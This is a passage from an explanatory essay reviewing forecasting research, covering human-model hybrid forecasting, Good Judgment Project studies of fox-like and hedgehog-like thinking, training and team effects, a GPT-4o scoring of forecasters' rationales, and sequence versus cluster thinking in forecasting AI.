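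The 547 people who used SAGE saw charts of past data where these existed, and about two-thirds of them could also see statistical forecasts. A control group of 538 people had neither charts nor statistical forecasts. The main model, ARIMA, extends a data series using its past values and the model's recent errors. SAGE combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records. It gave a model's forecast the same weight as the forecasts of eight average people on questions with a data series to extrapolate, and of four on other questions.

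SAGE's best official entry had a Brier score of 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 scale, an improvement of about 10% over the control group's best entry, which scored 0.3398. Benjamin and colleagues found that applying SAGE's method of combining forecasts to the control group's answers produced 31% of this gain. Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought the share to 97%, and adding the models' forecasts directly supplied the last 3%.

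The models may have helped more by influencing the people who saw them. On questions where the strongest model was available, the combined forecasts of people who could see model predictions scored 6% better than those of people who could not, though this difference alone was not statistically significant. Part of the overall gain could also have come from having more forecasters, because SAGE's best entry pooled both groups and so had about twice as many as the control. Among individuals, seeing the models helped skilled forecasters but not average ones.

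On their own, the best models were more accurate than the average person but slightly less accurate than the best combination of human forecasts. The best model and the combined human forecast tended to do badly on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores, and averaging works well in such cases. Simple models did best, partly because new data sources sometimes arrived only hours before the questions opened. An average of ARIMA and one other standard method clearly beat a neural network.

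Models are most useful when few people answer a question. SAGE gives a model the weight of eight average forecasters, so the model makes up half of the combined forecast if eight such people have answered, but a tenth if 72 have. When Benjamin and colleagues randomly deleted some of the human forecasts, accuracy fell less with the models included than without them. Such a system could therefore cover more questions with the same number of people.

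Complicated ways of combining forecasts do not necessarily beat a good average. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) used 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions from the Good Judgment Project. Martin's average gave more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often, and he then moved the result away from 50%, for example from 70% to 78%. He expected Bayesian networks, which can represent how the meaning of one cue depends on another, to do better once they had enough variables.

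The average did best, followed by the networks and then logistic regression. It scored 0.985 for discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This score is the chance that an event that happened has a higher forecast than one that did not. Moving the averages away from 50% cannot have raised this score, because it leaves their order unchanged, so the result must be due to the weighting and averaging. The comparison was not completely fair to the networks, because Martin gave them each person's forecast and its distance from the average, but not the average itself.

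## Whether foxes and hedgehogs can be measured and found again

The cases for foxes and for hedgehogs both rest mainly on Tetlock's findings from one questionnaire and 284 experts. The forecasting tournaments that began in 2011 let researchers look for the same pattern among other people answering other questions. Some researchers asked forecasters how they think, and others studied the rationales forecasters wrote to explain their probabilities.

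### Asking tournament forecasters about themselves

Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years of the Good Judgment Project and made at least 30 forecasts. IARPA chose the 199 questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt. Every forecaster had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, but they did not have to be specialists in politics. The project recruited them through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs.

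The forecasters reported their thinking style in three ways. For one question, they read a summary of Berlin's two types and rated themselves from 1 (very foxlike) to 5 (very hedgehog-like). They also completed an 11-item questionnaire on the need for closure and a seven-item one on actively open-minded thinking, which is readiness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view.

Because people could choose which questions to answer, Mellers and colleagues compared each person's Brier scores with other people's scores on the same questions. Forecasters who leaned toward the hedgehog style were slightly less accurate, with a correlation of 0.09. Need for closure was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.03. Actively open-minded people were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.10. Mellers and colleagues called only the last result statistically significant.

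The gap between 0.09 and 0.10 is too small to support that distinction. With 743 people, any correlation above about 0.07 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the self-rating should have been significant too unless many people skipped the question. Neither result matters much in practice, since a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in accuracy. Intelligence and political knowledge each correlated at 0.22 with accuracy.

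It is also unclear which measure produced the 0.09. A single question with five possible answers can only give scores from 1 to 5, but the paper's table lists scores from 1.9 to 6, with an average of 3.82. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, mention that people in the tournament also filled in a ten-item fox–hedgehog scale, and an average over ten items could be 1.9 or 6. If those items ran from 1 to 7, like the items on the other two questionnaires, the average of 3.82 would be just below the midpoint of 4. The typical forecaster would then have leaned slightly toward the fox, not slightly toward the hedgehog as Mellers and colleagues concluded.

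### A scale that does not hold together

Atanasov and Himmelstein tested the ten-item scale on 311 people from the Good Judgment Project who had worked alone. Hedgehogs were again slightly less accurate, but the correlation was only 0.08 and not statistically significant. Both analyses used data from the same tournament and probably from some of the same people, so this result is not an independent check on the earlier one.

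The ten-item scale had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.31, compared with the 0.81 that Tetlock reported for his thirteen items. The average correlation between items, calculated from these figures, was about 0.04 on the ten-item scale and about 0.25 on Tetlock's. Someone's answer to one of the ten questions was therefore almost no help in predicting their answer to another.

An unreliable questionnaire makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. If the errors are random, the loss follows a simple rule:

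observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scale × reliability of the accuracy scores)

Atanasov and Himmelstein put the reliability of the accuracy scores at 0.74. An observed correlation of 0.08 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.17. By the same rule, Tetlock's correlation of 0.30 to 0.35 would have shrunk to between 0.19 and 0.22 if he had used such a poor scale. With 311 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.08 runs from about −0.03 to 0.19, so the poor scale could account for much of the drop but probably not all of it.

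The choice of accuracy score may explain some of the remaining difference. Tetlock's correlation was with calibration, while the tournament researchers used overall accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that most tournament forecasters were fairly well calibrated and that the best ones stood out mainly for discrimination. These forecasters had learned how Brier scores work and saw their scores whenever a question closed, so they probably had less overconfidence for a fox's self-doubt to correct. Their questions also stayed open for an average of 109 days, whereas some of Tetlock's concerned events five years away. The tournament therefore hardly tested the long-range forecasts on which hedgehogs had done worst.

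Another possibility is that the questionnaire measures two traits instead of one. In a study published in 2017, researchers gave Tetlock's thirteen items to thousands of members of the public, in two Swiss samples and one German one. The items did not form a single scale, and the researchers kept only six, in two groups of three. One group, which they called hedgehogness, reflected a liking for order, quick decisions and clear answers. The other, which they called foxiness, reflected openness to opposing views.

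Scores on the hedgehog and fox items had a slight positive correlation, 0.20, in the Swiss sample with a reported figure. The correlation should have been negative if the two styles were opposite ends of one scale. One person can therefore score high on both. In Tetlock's method, fox answers offset hedgehog answers. A finance minister who has a firm doctrine and enjoys arguing with its critics could therefore get the same middling total as one who has no doctrine and avoids arguments, even though the two might well forecast very differently.

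The two short scales had low reliability, at 0.55 and 0.51, and nobody in these samples made forecasts. Some of the positive correlation may come from people who tend to agree with any survey statement. The same tendency could explain why respondents who scored high on both scales rated their employers higher than those who scored low on both, since the ratings also ran from "disagree" to "agree". Even so, the Swiss and German results are not entirely surprising, because Tetlock's analysis had also produced a second factor, decisiveness.

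### A small advantage for open-mindedness

Actively open-minded thinking has had a slightly better record than the fox–hedgehog scale, though not a consistent one. Atanasov and Himmelstein again found a correlation with accuracy of about 0.10 among 379 Good Judgment forecasters. In their summary of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, open-minded people did better in the first season, which used volunteers, but not in the second, which used paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

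In the table, a positive correlation means that the more foxlike or open-minded people forecast better.

| Measure | Forecasters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's thirteen-item scale (calibration only) | 284 experts | 0.30 to 0.35 |
| Self-rating as fox or hedgehog | 743, Good Judgment Project | 0.09 |
| Ten-item fox–hedgehog scale | 311, Good Judgment Project | 0.08 |
| Low need for closure | 743, Good Judgment Project | 0.03 |
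| Actively open-minded thinking | 743, Good Judgment Project | 0.10 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 379, Good Judgment Project | 0.10 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 326 volunteers, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 547 paid workers, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 0.00 |

Careless work by the paid forecasters does not explain the zero correlation well, because two tests of mathematical reasoning predicted accuracy about twice as well among them as among the volunteers, with correlations of around 0.30 instead of 0.15. Those tests measured what people could do, whereas the researchers measured open-mindedness only by self-report.

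Almost everyone in the Good Judgment Project described themselves as open-minded. The average score was 5.91 out of 7, and nobody scored below 4. A trait that hardly varies within a group cannot explain much of the difference in its members' accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein illustrate this with an imaginary tournament open only to people with IQs above 140, where intelligence would seem to matter little. Open-mindedness might predict accuracy better among people who differed more in it, such as Tetlock's experts.

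Part of open-minded forecasters' small advantage may also come from other traits, since they knew slightly more about politics and did slightly better on the reasoning tests. When Mellers and colleagues put all these traits into one regression along with training and teamwork, open-mindedness no longer made a significant difference. In a more complex model, it still made a small difference.

### What forecasters write

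Researchers can examine the rationales people give on particular questions instead of relying on how they describe themselves. Tetlock had already tried this with his experts and found that those whose recorded thoughts recognized several sides of a problem and connected them were better calibrated, with a correlation of 0.31.

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, compared the rationales written by the 500 most accurate and the 500 least accurate forecasters in their data from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The accurate group wrote nearly 50% more per forecast, quoted outside sources more often and used less emotional language. They also wrote more about the past and less about the present and future, and they expressed uncertainty more often.

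Using only the text, a computer program could tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. "However" at the start of a sentence was one of the strongest signs of an accurate forecaster, which fits Gardner and Tetlock's description of foxes. But "also" was another of the strongest signs, and it adds to a case as a hedgehog's "moreover" does.

Phrases such as "there is no" and "it seems unlikely" were also signs of accuracy, while "there will be" was a sign of inaccuracy. These phrases reflect what people are predicting as well as how they think. Tetlock's experts tended to expect too much change. If the website's users did the same, the program may partly have separated people who expected things to happen from people who did not. That cannot be the whole explanation, because "will still be" was also a sign of inaccuracy.

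In 2022, the forecasting researcher Christopher Karvetski and his coauthors published a study that looked for particular kinds of reasoning. They wanted to know whether forecasters mentioned a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases. They also used software to score how far a rationale combined considerations that pull in different directions and how far it combined considerations that support each other. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the correlations with accuracy for two sets of forecasts:

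| Feature of the rationale | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison class | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Opposing considerations | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Supporting considerations | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Length | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Focus on the future | −0.09 | −0.21 |

Giving opposing considerations correlated more strongly with accuracy than giving supporting ones, as we would expect if foxes forecast better. But people who gave many reasons for one side were also more accurate than average. This may be partly because longer answers have room for more reasons of every kind.

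### Sixty patterns and a language model

Software that looks for words like "however" cannot judge whether the objection that follows is serious. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, including Tetlock (2026), therefore had a large language model read the rationales. They described 60 patterns of reasoning, such as relying on gut feeling or using statistics, and stated in advance whether they expected each to go with better or worse forecasts.

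Karvetski and colleagues began with 424,764 rationales from the Good Judgment Project's four seasons. Many contained no reasoning, and the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast" alone appeared more than 37,000 times. The team kept only each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463. They gave each rationale to OpenAI's GPT-4o with the question and the forecaster's probability, and the model scored every pattern as 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. Scoring the whole set cost about $400.

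The team then used LASSO regression to combine the pattern scores into one overall score. LASSO gives a weight to each pattern that helps predict accuracy and sets the other weights to zero. To avoid giving weight to patterns that predicted accuracy only by chance, the team fitted the weights on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing.

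For a single forecast, accuracy meant how far the forecaster beat the crowd:

accuracy = crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

A forecaster's accuracy was the crowd's score minus their own, which adjusts for the difficulty of the question. The crowd's forecast was the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 70% and a forecaster's is 90%. If the event happens, the crowd scores 0.09 and the forecaster 0.01, for an accuracy of 0.08. If it does not, the crowd scores 0.49 and the forecaster 0.81, for an accuracy of −0.32.

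The overall score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. The correlation rose to 0.51 when Karvetski and colleagues averaged each forecaster's results over a season, mostly because the luck that strongly affects single forecasts largely cancels out. Older methods of analyzing text had correlations of only 0.06 for single forecasts and 0.39 for forecasters' averages.

A correlation of 0.51 is much higher than any questionnaire about thinking style has produced in these tournaments. But the overall score combines many habits that have little to do with being a fox, such as paying attention to the deadline. The pattern with the largest positive weight was a match between the rationale and the stated probability. The study's evidence about foxes comes from the patterns that resemble fox or hedgehog reasoning.

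| Pattern | What GPT-4o looked for | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialectical reasoning | Factors that point to different conclusions | 0 | 0 |
| Actively open-minded | Willingness to seek and consider contrary evidence | 0 | 0.003 |
| Scenario reasoning | Several plausible futures | 0 | 0 |
| Simplification bias | A complex situation reduced to a simplistic view | −0.005 | −0.036 |
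| Confirmation bias | Evidence for one outcome and no search for evidence of others | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Extreme confidence | Near certainty about the outcome | −0.019 | 0 |
| Inside view | No use of past cases | 0 | −0.027 |

Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy on different scales for single forecasts and for forecasters, so the weights can be compared only within a column. For forecasters, oversimplifying had the largest negative weight of any pattern. Faults typical of hedgehogs lowered the overall score, but it hardly rose with the virtues typical of foxes.

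A habit with a weight of zero may still be useful, because LASSO tends to keep only one of several patterns that carry the same information. For example, a rationale that weighs both sides is unlikely to show much confirmation bias, so penalizing confirmation bias may already reward weighing both sides.

The link between oversimplified rationales and poorer forecasts is also weaker evidence against hedgehogs than it seems. Half the rationales were no more than 35 words long, and a hurried forecaster with no theory can write something simplistic at that length. A hedgehog might write a long, intricate defense of one idea. Karvetski and colleagues themselves link the pattern to low-effort thinking.

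GPT-4o's judgment of what counts as simplistic was also unstable. When the team had it look only for that pattern in a sample of 500 rationales, it found at least some oversimplification in 494. It was more selective when given all 60 descriptions together. The overall result was more stable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring all the patterns together, produced correlations of 0.15 for single forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters, close to GPT-4o's.

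The older text measures suggest that looking at past cases matters more than balance. Karvetski and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on these measures, and for forecasters, using a comparison class had the largest weight, 0.048, compared with 0.004 for combining opposing considerations. A fox might consult past cases among many other sources, but someone who relied on a single good base rate and ignored everything else would also score well on this measure without thinking much like a fox.

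Foxes are also supposed to express uncertainty readily, but studies disagree on whether doing so goes with accuracy. Zong and colleagues found that accurate forecasters made more uncertain statements, and the 2022 study found a correlation of 0.17 between tentative wording and accuracy. But in Zong and colleagues' second dataset, which covered financial analysts' predictions of company earnings, uncertain wording went with worse forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues' overall score also penalized speculation with words like "could" and "might". Forecasters may hedge because they have noticed real uncertainty or because they have nothing definite to say.

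Forecasters who complained that a situation was too complex to predict were slightly more accurate than others, with a correlation of 0.12, although Karvetski and colleagues had expected them to do badly. This complaint resembles the view on Tetlock's questionnaire that politics is more like a cloud than a clock.

### Why weak forecasters are easier to spot

Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasters into nine equal groups by overall score and calculated each group's average accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.24 on their standardized scale from the lowest group to the third, by 0.12 from the fourth to the sixth, and by 0.08 from the seventh to the ninth. For single forecasts, most of the improvement came in the bottom third, where accuracy rose by 0.09, compared with 0.01 in the middle third and 0.02 in the top third.

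This is probably because bad reasoning is easier to see in a written rationale than good information is. One forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before January 2014, reasoning that time was running out and that Kim Jong Un had not signaled any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. Someone who put the chance at 8% could have written the same rationale. When a rationale has no obvious faults, the forecast's accuracy depends on whether the facts are right and weighted correctly, and a short explanation gives little evidence of either.

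People who read rationales have similar trouble. In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated 5,190 of the rationales for usefulness. Their ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the overall score on the same rationales. The raters preferred rationales that were longer and contained facts. Length correlated at 0.62 with their ratings but was almost unrelated to accuracy. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the raters because only GPT-4o saw each forecaster's probability, so the raters could not tell whether the probability matched the explanation.

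GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because the tournament ended in 2015, so the model could have learned how the events turned out and marked down rationales that pointed the wrong way. Karvetski and colleagues checked this with 42,809 rationales from a newer study, whose questions were not resolved until the summer of 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended. Without refitting the weights, they found that the overall score's correlation with accuracy was 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, only slightly lower than before. Knowledge of the outcomes therefore cannot explain most of the result. Human readers did better than they had on the earlier rationales. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, a little higher than the overall score's, but their correlation with the accuracy of forecasters was 0.33, still lower than the score's.

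Karvetski and colleagues followed forecasters from one season to the next and found that past accuracy predicted later accuracy better than the overall score for their written rationales did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.55. The score is most useful for new forecasters, who have no record yet. It can also help in choosing whose forecasts to combine. When the team took the first 30 forecasts on each question and kept only those from the people with the best overall scores, the combined forecast tended to be more accurate. Choosing forecasts by the quality of each single rationale helped much less, especially when the team combined them by taking the median, which already limits the influence of a few very bad forecasts.

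## Whether thinking like a fox causes better forecasts

Tetlock studied experts whose habits of mind were already formed, so the foxes may have forecast better because of something else they shared. They may have known more or been more intelligent, or they may just have avoided probabilities near 0% and 100%, where mistakes hurt accuracy scores most.

### Knowledge, intelligence and effort

Tetlock's results are evidence against the idea that knowledge explains foxes' better forecasts, since education, experience and access to classified information made no significant difference to his experts' accuracy. The Good Judgment Project allows a more direct check, because its volunteers took tests and also described how they think.

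A trait such as knowledge can create a misleading link between thinking style and accuracy only if it goes with both. In the simplest case, the size of the misleading link is a product:

misleading correlation = (trait's correlation with style) × (trait's correlation with accuracy)

Among the 743 volunteers in Mellers and colleagues' study, people who leaned toward the hedgehog style did slightly worse on one test of political knowledge, with a correlation of 0.09. Scores on that test had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02, so knowledge explains roughly a fifth of the correlation between style and accuracy, which was also 0.09. Intelligence explains none of it, because hedgehogs did very slightly better on all four reasoning tests, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.05. That difference would have made the foxes' advantage look slightly smaller.

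Hedgehogs also spent slightly less time on a question before forecasting, and people who took longer were more accurate. The same calculation gives about 0.02 again. But time is not clearly a rival explanation. Weighing many considerations takes longer, so adjusting for time might remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

These volunteers were unusually able. They averaged 2.10 out of 3 on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, close to the 2.18 that MIT students had averaged. Intelligence may have varied more, or mattered more, among Tetlock's experts. Among the volunteers, its correlation with accuracy was 0.22. If the correlation was no higher among the experts, intelligence could not fully explain the correlation of 0.30 to 0.35 that Tetlock found between fox-like thinking and accuracy, even if fox-like thinking and intelligence had been perfectly correlated.

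### Whether foxes were only cautious

Caution is a more serious alternative explanation. It could explain most of the foxes' advantage in calibration, which is what Tetlock's correlation measured, but it cannot explain their better discrimination.

It could also explain why the foxes' advantage nearly vanished in the later tournaments, where researchers scored overall accuracy. Suppose a fox and a hedgehog sort questions equally well into two groups, one in which events happen 70% of the time and one in which they happen 30% of the time. At first the hedgehog forecasts 90% and 10%, and the fox forecasts 75% and 25%. After months of seeing their Brier scores, the hedgehog has moved to 75% and 25%, and the fox to 70% and 30%.

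| | Hedgehog's expected score | Fox's expected score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 0.2500 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |
| After feedback | 0.2125 | 0.2100 | 0.0025 |

The gap shrinks to a fifteenth of its former size, though neither forecaster knows any more about the world. After that, who does well will depend on differences in discrimination.

The results for the Good Judgment volunteers were similar. Atanasov and Himmelstein split each person's questions in half and found that discrimination on one half correlated with overall accuracy on the other at 0.57, compared with 0.36 for calibration.

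They also measured boldness as the distance between a person's first forecast on each question and a forecast that gave every outcome the same chance. They used first forecasts because attentive people move toward 0% or 100% as a deadline approaches. Bolder forecasters made smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.19, or −0.15 when the errors came from the other half of the questions. One table omits the minus signs, which would reverse the finding, but the text, the regressions and the full table of correlations all show that bolder forecasters were more accurate. Boldness had a correlation of 0.32 with discrimination and almost none (0.05) with calibration error.

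That makes sense for people who are well calibrated. If events they give a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, their average score on those forecasts is 0.24, and on their 90% forecasts it is 0.09. They can make bold forecasts when they have good information, but a timid forecaster would not improve their score by exaggerating their confidence.

Forecasters whose first estimates were far from the crowd's did much worse than others. When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined their measures, the most accurate people tended to be those who started close to the crowd's forecast and were also fairly extreme. Their boldness usually differed from that of a hedgehog who is certain of a coup that nobody else expects.

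Self-described foxes were no more cautious than hedgehogs in this group. The correlation between the fox–hedgehog scale and boldness was −0.01, but the scale was unreliable and there were only 311 people, so the true correlation could be about 0.2 in either direction. Caution looks like a poor explanation of good forecasting among the volunteers, though foxes had hardly any advantage in this group. It remains a plausible explanation for much of what Tetlock found among overconfident experts who had no regular scores to learn from. The shorter questions and the poor scale could also have shrunk the fox advantage, so its decline does not show how much of the original advantage came from caution.

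### Forty-five minutes of training

Random assignment lets chance decide who gets the treatment, so large groups start out much alike, even in hidden ways. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report randomized experiments from the first two years of the Good Judgment Project in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, one for each combination of three training conditions and three ways of working. People received no training, a course in scenarios, or a course in probability, with each course lasting about 45 minutes. They worked alone, worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, or joined teams of up to 25 that exchanged news and arguments on a website.

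The scenario course taught people to imagine more possible futures and set them out in decision trees. It warned them against expecting too much change and against assigning mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%. The probability course taught them to look for comparable past cases, average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and extrapolate trends. It also warned them about overconfidence and about looking only for evidence that supports their view.

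The second year kept the probability course and the teams, which now had at most 15 members each. The scores below are on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1: alone, scenario course | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Year 1: alone, probability course | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1: team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
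| Year 1: team, probability course | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2: alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2: alone, probability course | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2: team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2: team, probability course | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

For people working alone, the probability course, which took less than an hour, cut errors by 6% to 10%, depending on the year and the stage of the question. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues estimate the benefit of training at about 8% to 10% in each of the tournament's four seasons. They compare it to the advantage of scoring one and a half standard deviations higher on tests of reasoning.

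Year 2 was a less clean experiment because most participants returned from Year 1 and many stayed in the same group. Some people in the untrained group had taken the scenario course the year before, which probably made the benefit of training look smaller than it was.

Training improved both calibration and discrimination, so it did more than make forecasters less confident. They were somewhat overconfident, though. When they gave a forecast of 100% in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

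The benefit is an average over many questions, and good habits can produce a worse forecast on any one of them. In September 2011, the tournament asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the usual frequency for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

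### How much of the training was foxlike

The probability course taught some foxlike habits, such as averaging several estimates and looking for contrary evidence. But a forecaster who extrapolates from one good base rate is following the course equally well, and Tetlock's statistical models did something similar without combining different perspectives. The experiment tested the course as a whole, so it cannot show which lesson helped.

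The scenario course came closer to teaching people to consider more possibilities. In the full Year 1 results, it improved accuracy, though less than the probability course did. In a later analysis limited to people who had answered more than 30 questions, the two courses improved accuracy by similar amounts, 11% and 10%. This is surprising because Tetlock's scenario exercises had made his foxes less accurate. The course's warnings against predicting too much change and giving probabilities that don't add up to 100% may explain the difference, since his foxes had made those errors.

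In the project's fourth season, trained forecasters could tick which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Those who ticked comparison with similar past cases were more accurate. Accuracy was lower among those who ticked seeking out other political perspectives, the most foxlike of the ten. Seeking other perspectives may not have caused the lower accuracy, because forecasters chose what to tick and may turn to other people's opinions when they have found little solid evidence of their own. Those who ticked reviewing past mistakes also did worse, most likely because people review mistakes after making them.

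### What a team adds

Teams are a better test of whether drawing on many views improves accuracy, because forecasters were randomly assigned to them. Teams also helped more than training did. In the sample of 743, Mellers and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with teamwork and 0.17 with training.

Sharing reasons and news articles seems to have helped forecasters much more than seeing each other's forecasts did. Among the untrained in Year 1, the average score in the last week of a question was 0.31 for people working alone, 0.30 for those who could see the spread of others' forecasts but not discuss them, and 0.22 for those in teams. Team members who posted more comments were also more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2 in both years.

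But teams also differed from individuals in other ways. The project gave them extra instruction in keeping high standards of evidence, explaining forecasts and criticizing each other constructively. Teammates also encouraged one another and revised their forecasts a little more often. Mellers and colleagues found that teamwork still improved accuracy after they accounted for how many times people revised their forecasts and when they made their first one. They could not separate the effect of hearing more considerations from the effects of encouragement, instruction and having teammates catch mistakes.

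At the end of the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. These teams beat everyone else by a wide margin, scoring 0.07 in the last week of a question. This comparison was not a randomized experiment, because the project left no equally good forecasters in ordinary teams. It also didn't test whether foxes forecast better. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that the project chose superforecasters by accuracy and never used the fox–hedgehog scale, although David Epstein's book *Range* (2019) describes it as finding the "foxiest forecasters".

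### Frequent, small changes of mind

A forecaster who collects many weak cues should revise often and in small steps. Atanasov and colleagues looked for this pattern in 515 people who worked alone on the tournament's questions. On average, they made two forecasts per question, including the first, and moved by 20 percentage points at each change. More frequent changes correlated with greater accuracy at 0.32, and smaller changes did so more strongly, at 0.49.

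The researchers sorted people by their habits on one set of questions and scored them on another, again on the 0-to-2 scale:

| Changes of forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

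The best group beat the worst by 0.140, and 0.119 of that came from discrimination. Even the worst group was fairly well calibrated.

Changing a forecast in small steps is different from refusing to change it. People who kept re-entering the same forecast were slightly less accurate than others. This finding does not support the behavior of Tetlock's hedgehogs, who barely changed their views after a failed forecast.

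But revising in small steps may be a sign of skill rather than a cause of it. People who moved in small steps had better forecasts from the start, so they had less to correct. People who revised often started no better than others but later became more accurate than them. They also logged in more, followed more links to the news and knew more about politics, and any of these could explain their progress.

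To test whether smaller changes make forecasts more accurate, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with different step sizes. If someone had raised a forecast from 25% to 45%, for example, a 30% smaller step would have taken it to 39%. Shrinking everyone's steps by up to 30% made their final forecasts as much as 4% worse, while enlarging the steps by 20% to 30% made the forecasts 0.3% better. The researchers therefore warn against simply telling people to make smaller changes.

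Training made people's revisions 12% smaller, and a statistical analysis attributed 29% of the training's benefit to this. That analysis assumes that nothing else links small revisions to accuracy. If training mainly improved people's first forecasts, smaller revisions would have followed anyway. The project randomly assigned the training, but not the size or number of revisions. Both were only weakly correlated with the fox–hedgehog scale, at 0.07 at most.

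### Varying only the number of considerations

To find out whether using more considerations improves a forecast, researchers would have to vary the number of considerations and keep everything else the same. They could give every forecaster the same nine short pieces of evidence and argument on each question. For each question, they would randomly assign each forecaster to base the forecast on the one piece that seemed most important, on three, or on all nine. Everyone would have the same amount of time and write an explanation of the same length, so a forecaster using one piece would have to think it through in depth, as a good hedgehog might.

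Each person would forecast in all three ways, so differences in intelligence and knowledge would largely cancel out. Using the same file would ensure that people with more considerations didn't also have more to read. Nobody would get training, teammates or scores until the end.

The researchers should report calibration and discrimination separately. If nine considerations improved only calibration, breadth would be helping by reducing overconfidence, and a short lesson in being less confident might work as well. An improvement in discrimination would mean that people had learned something by combining the evidence.

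The study would have to be large. If single forecasts differ in Brier score by a standard deviation of 0.2, each of the three conditions needs 3,200 independent forecasts for a difference of 0.01 between two conditions to be twice its standard error. Forecasts on the same question are not independent, because they share an outcome, so the study would need more forecasts than that, spread over many questions. A tournament could provide enough, since the groups that Mellers and colleagues compared made more than 80,000 forecasts on yes-or-no questions in the first year.

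## One deep model or many weak cues: the argument about AI

People who forecast AI have argued since at least 2008 about whether to rely on one deep model or many weak cues. A deep model is a single causal theory or close analogy from which a forecaster derives many predictions. Weak cues, such as surveys, trend lines and past cases, each shift a probability only a little. Some defenders of weak cues cite Tetlock's foxes, but his result does not settle the argument in their favor, because he compared people with different habits of mind and the argument about AI is over which methods suit a question that nobody has faced before.

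### Chains and clusters

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the choice in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker breaks a decision into key questions, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker considers what several perspectives imply about the decision and weighs the conclusions, limiting the influence of the uncertain ones. Karnofsky wrote that his distinction overlaps substantially with Tetlock's.

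His main example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonization more likely. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each would save per dollar, then adjusts for her doubts. She halves the vaccination estimate twice. She cuts the space estimate by 95%, then 75%, 80% and 95%, reducing it to 1/8,000 of its original value. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other's, which it could easily be if she counts everyone who might live on other planets. The cluster thinker treats the same calculation as one uncertain point in favor of the space charity. Expert opinion and the better record of charities like the vaccination one can outweigh that point, however many lives the space charity is estimated to save.

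Karnofsky worried that one bad step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. He cited Hanson's argument for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. The argument depends on ten propositions, and Hanson gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If the propositions are independent and each has a 65% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 1.3%. If one of them actually has a chance of one in 100,000, the combined chance drops to about one in five million.

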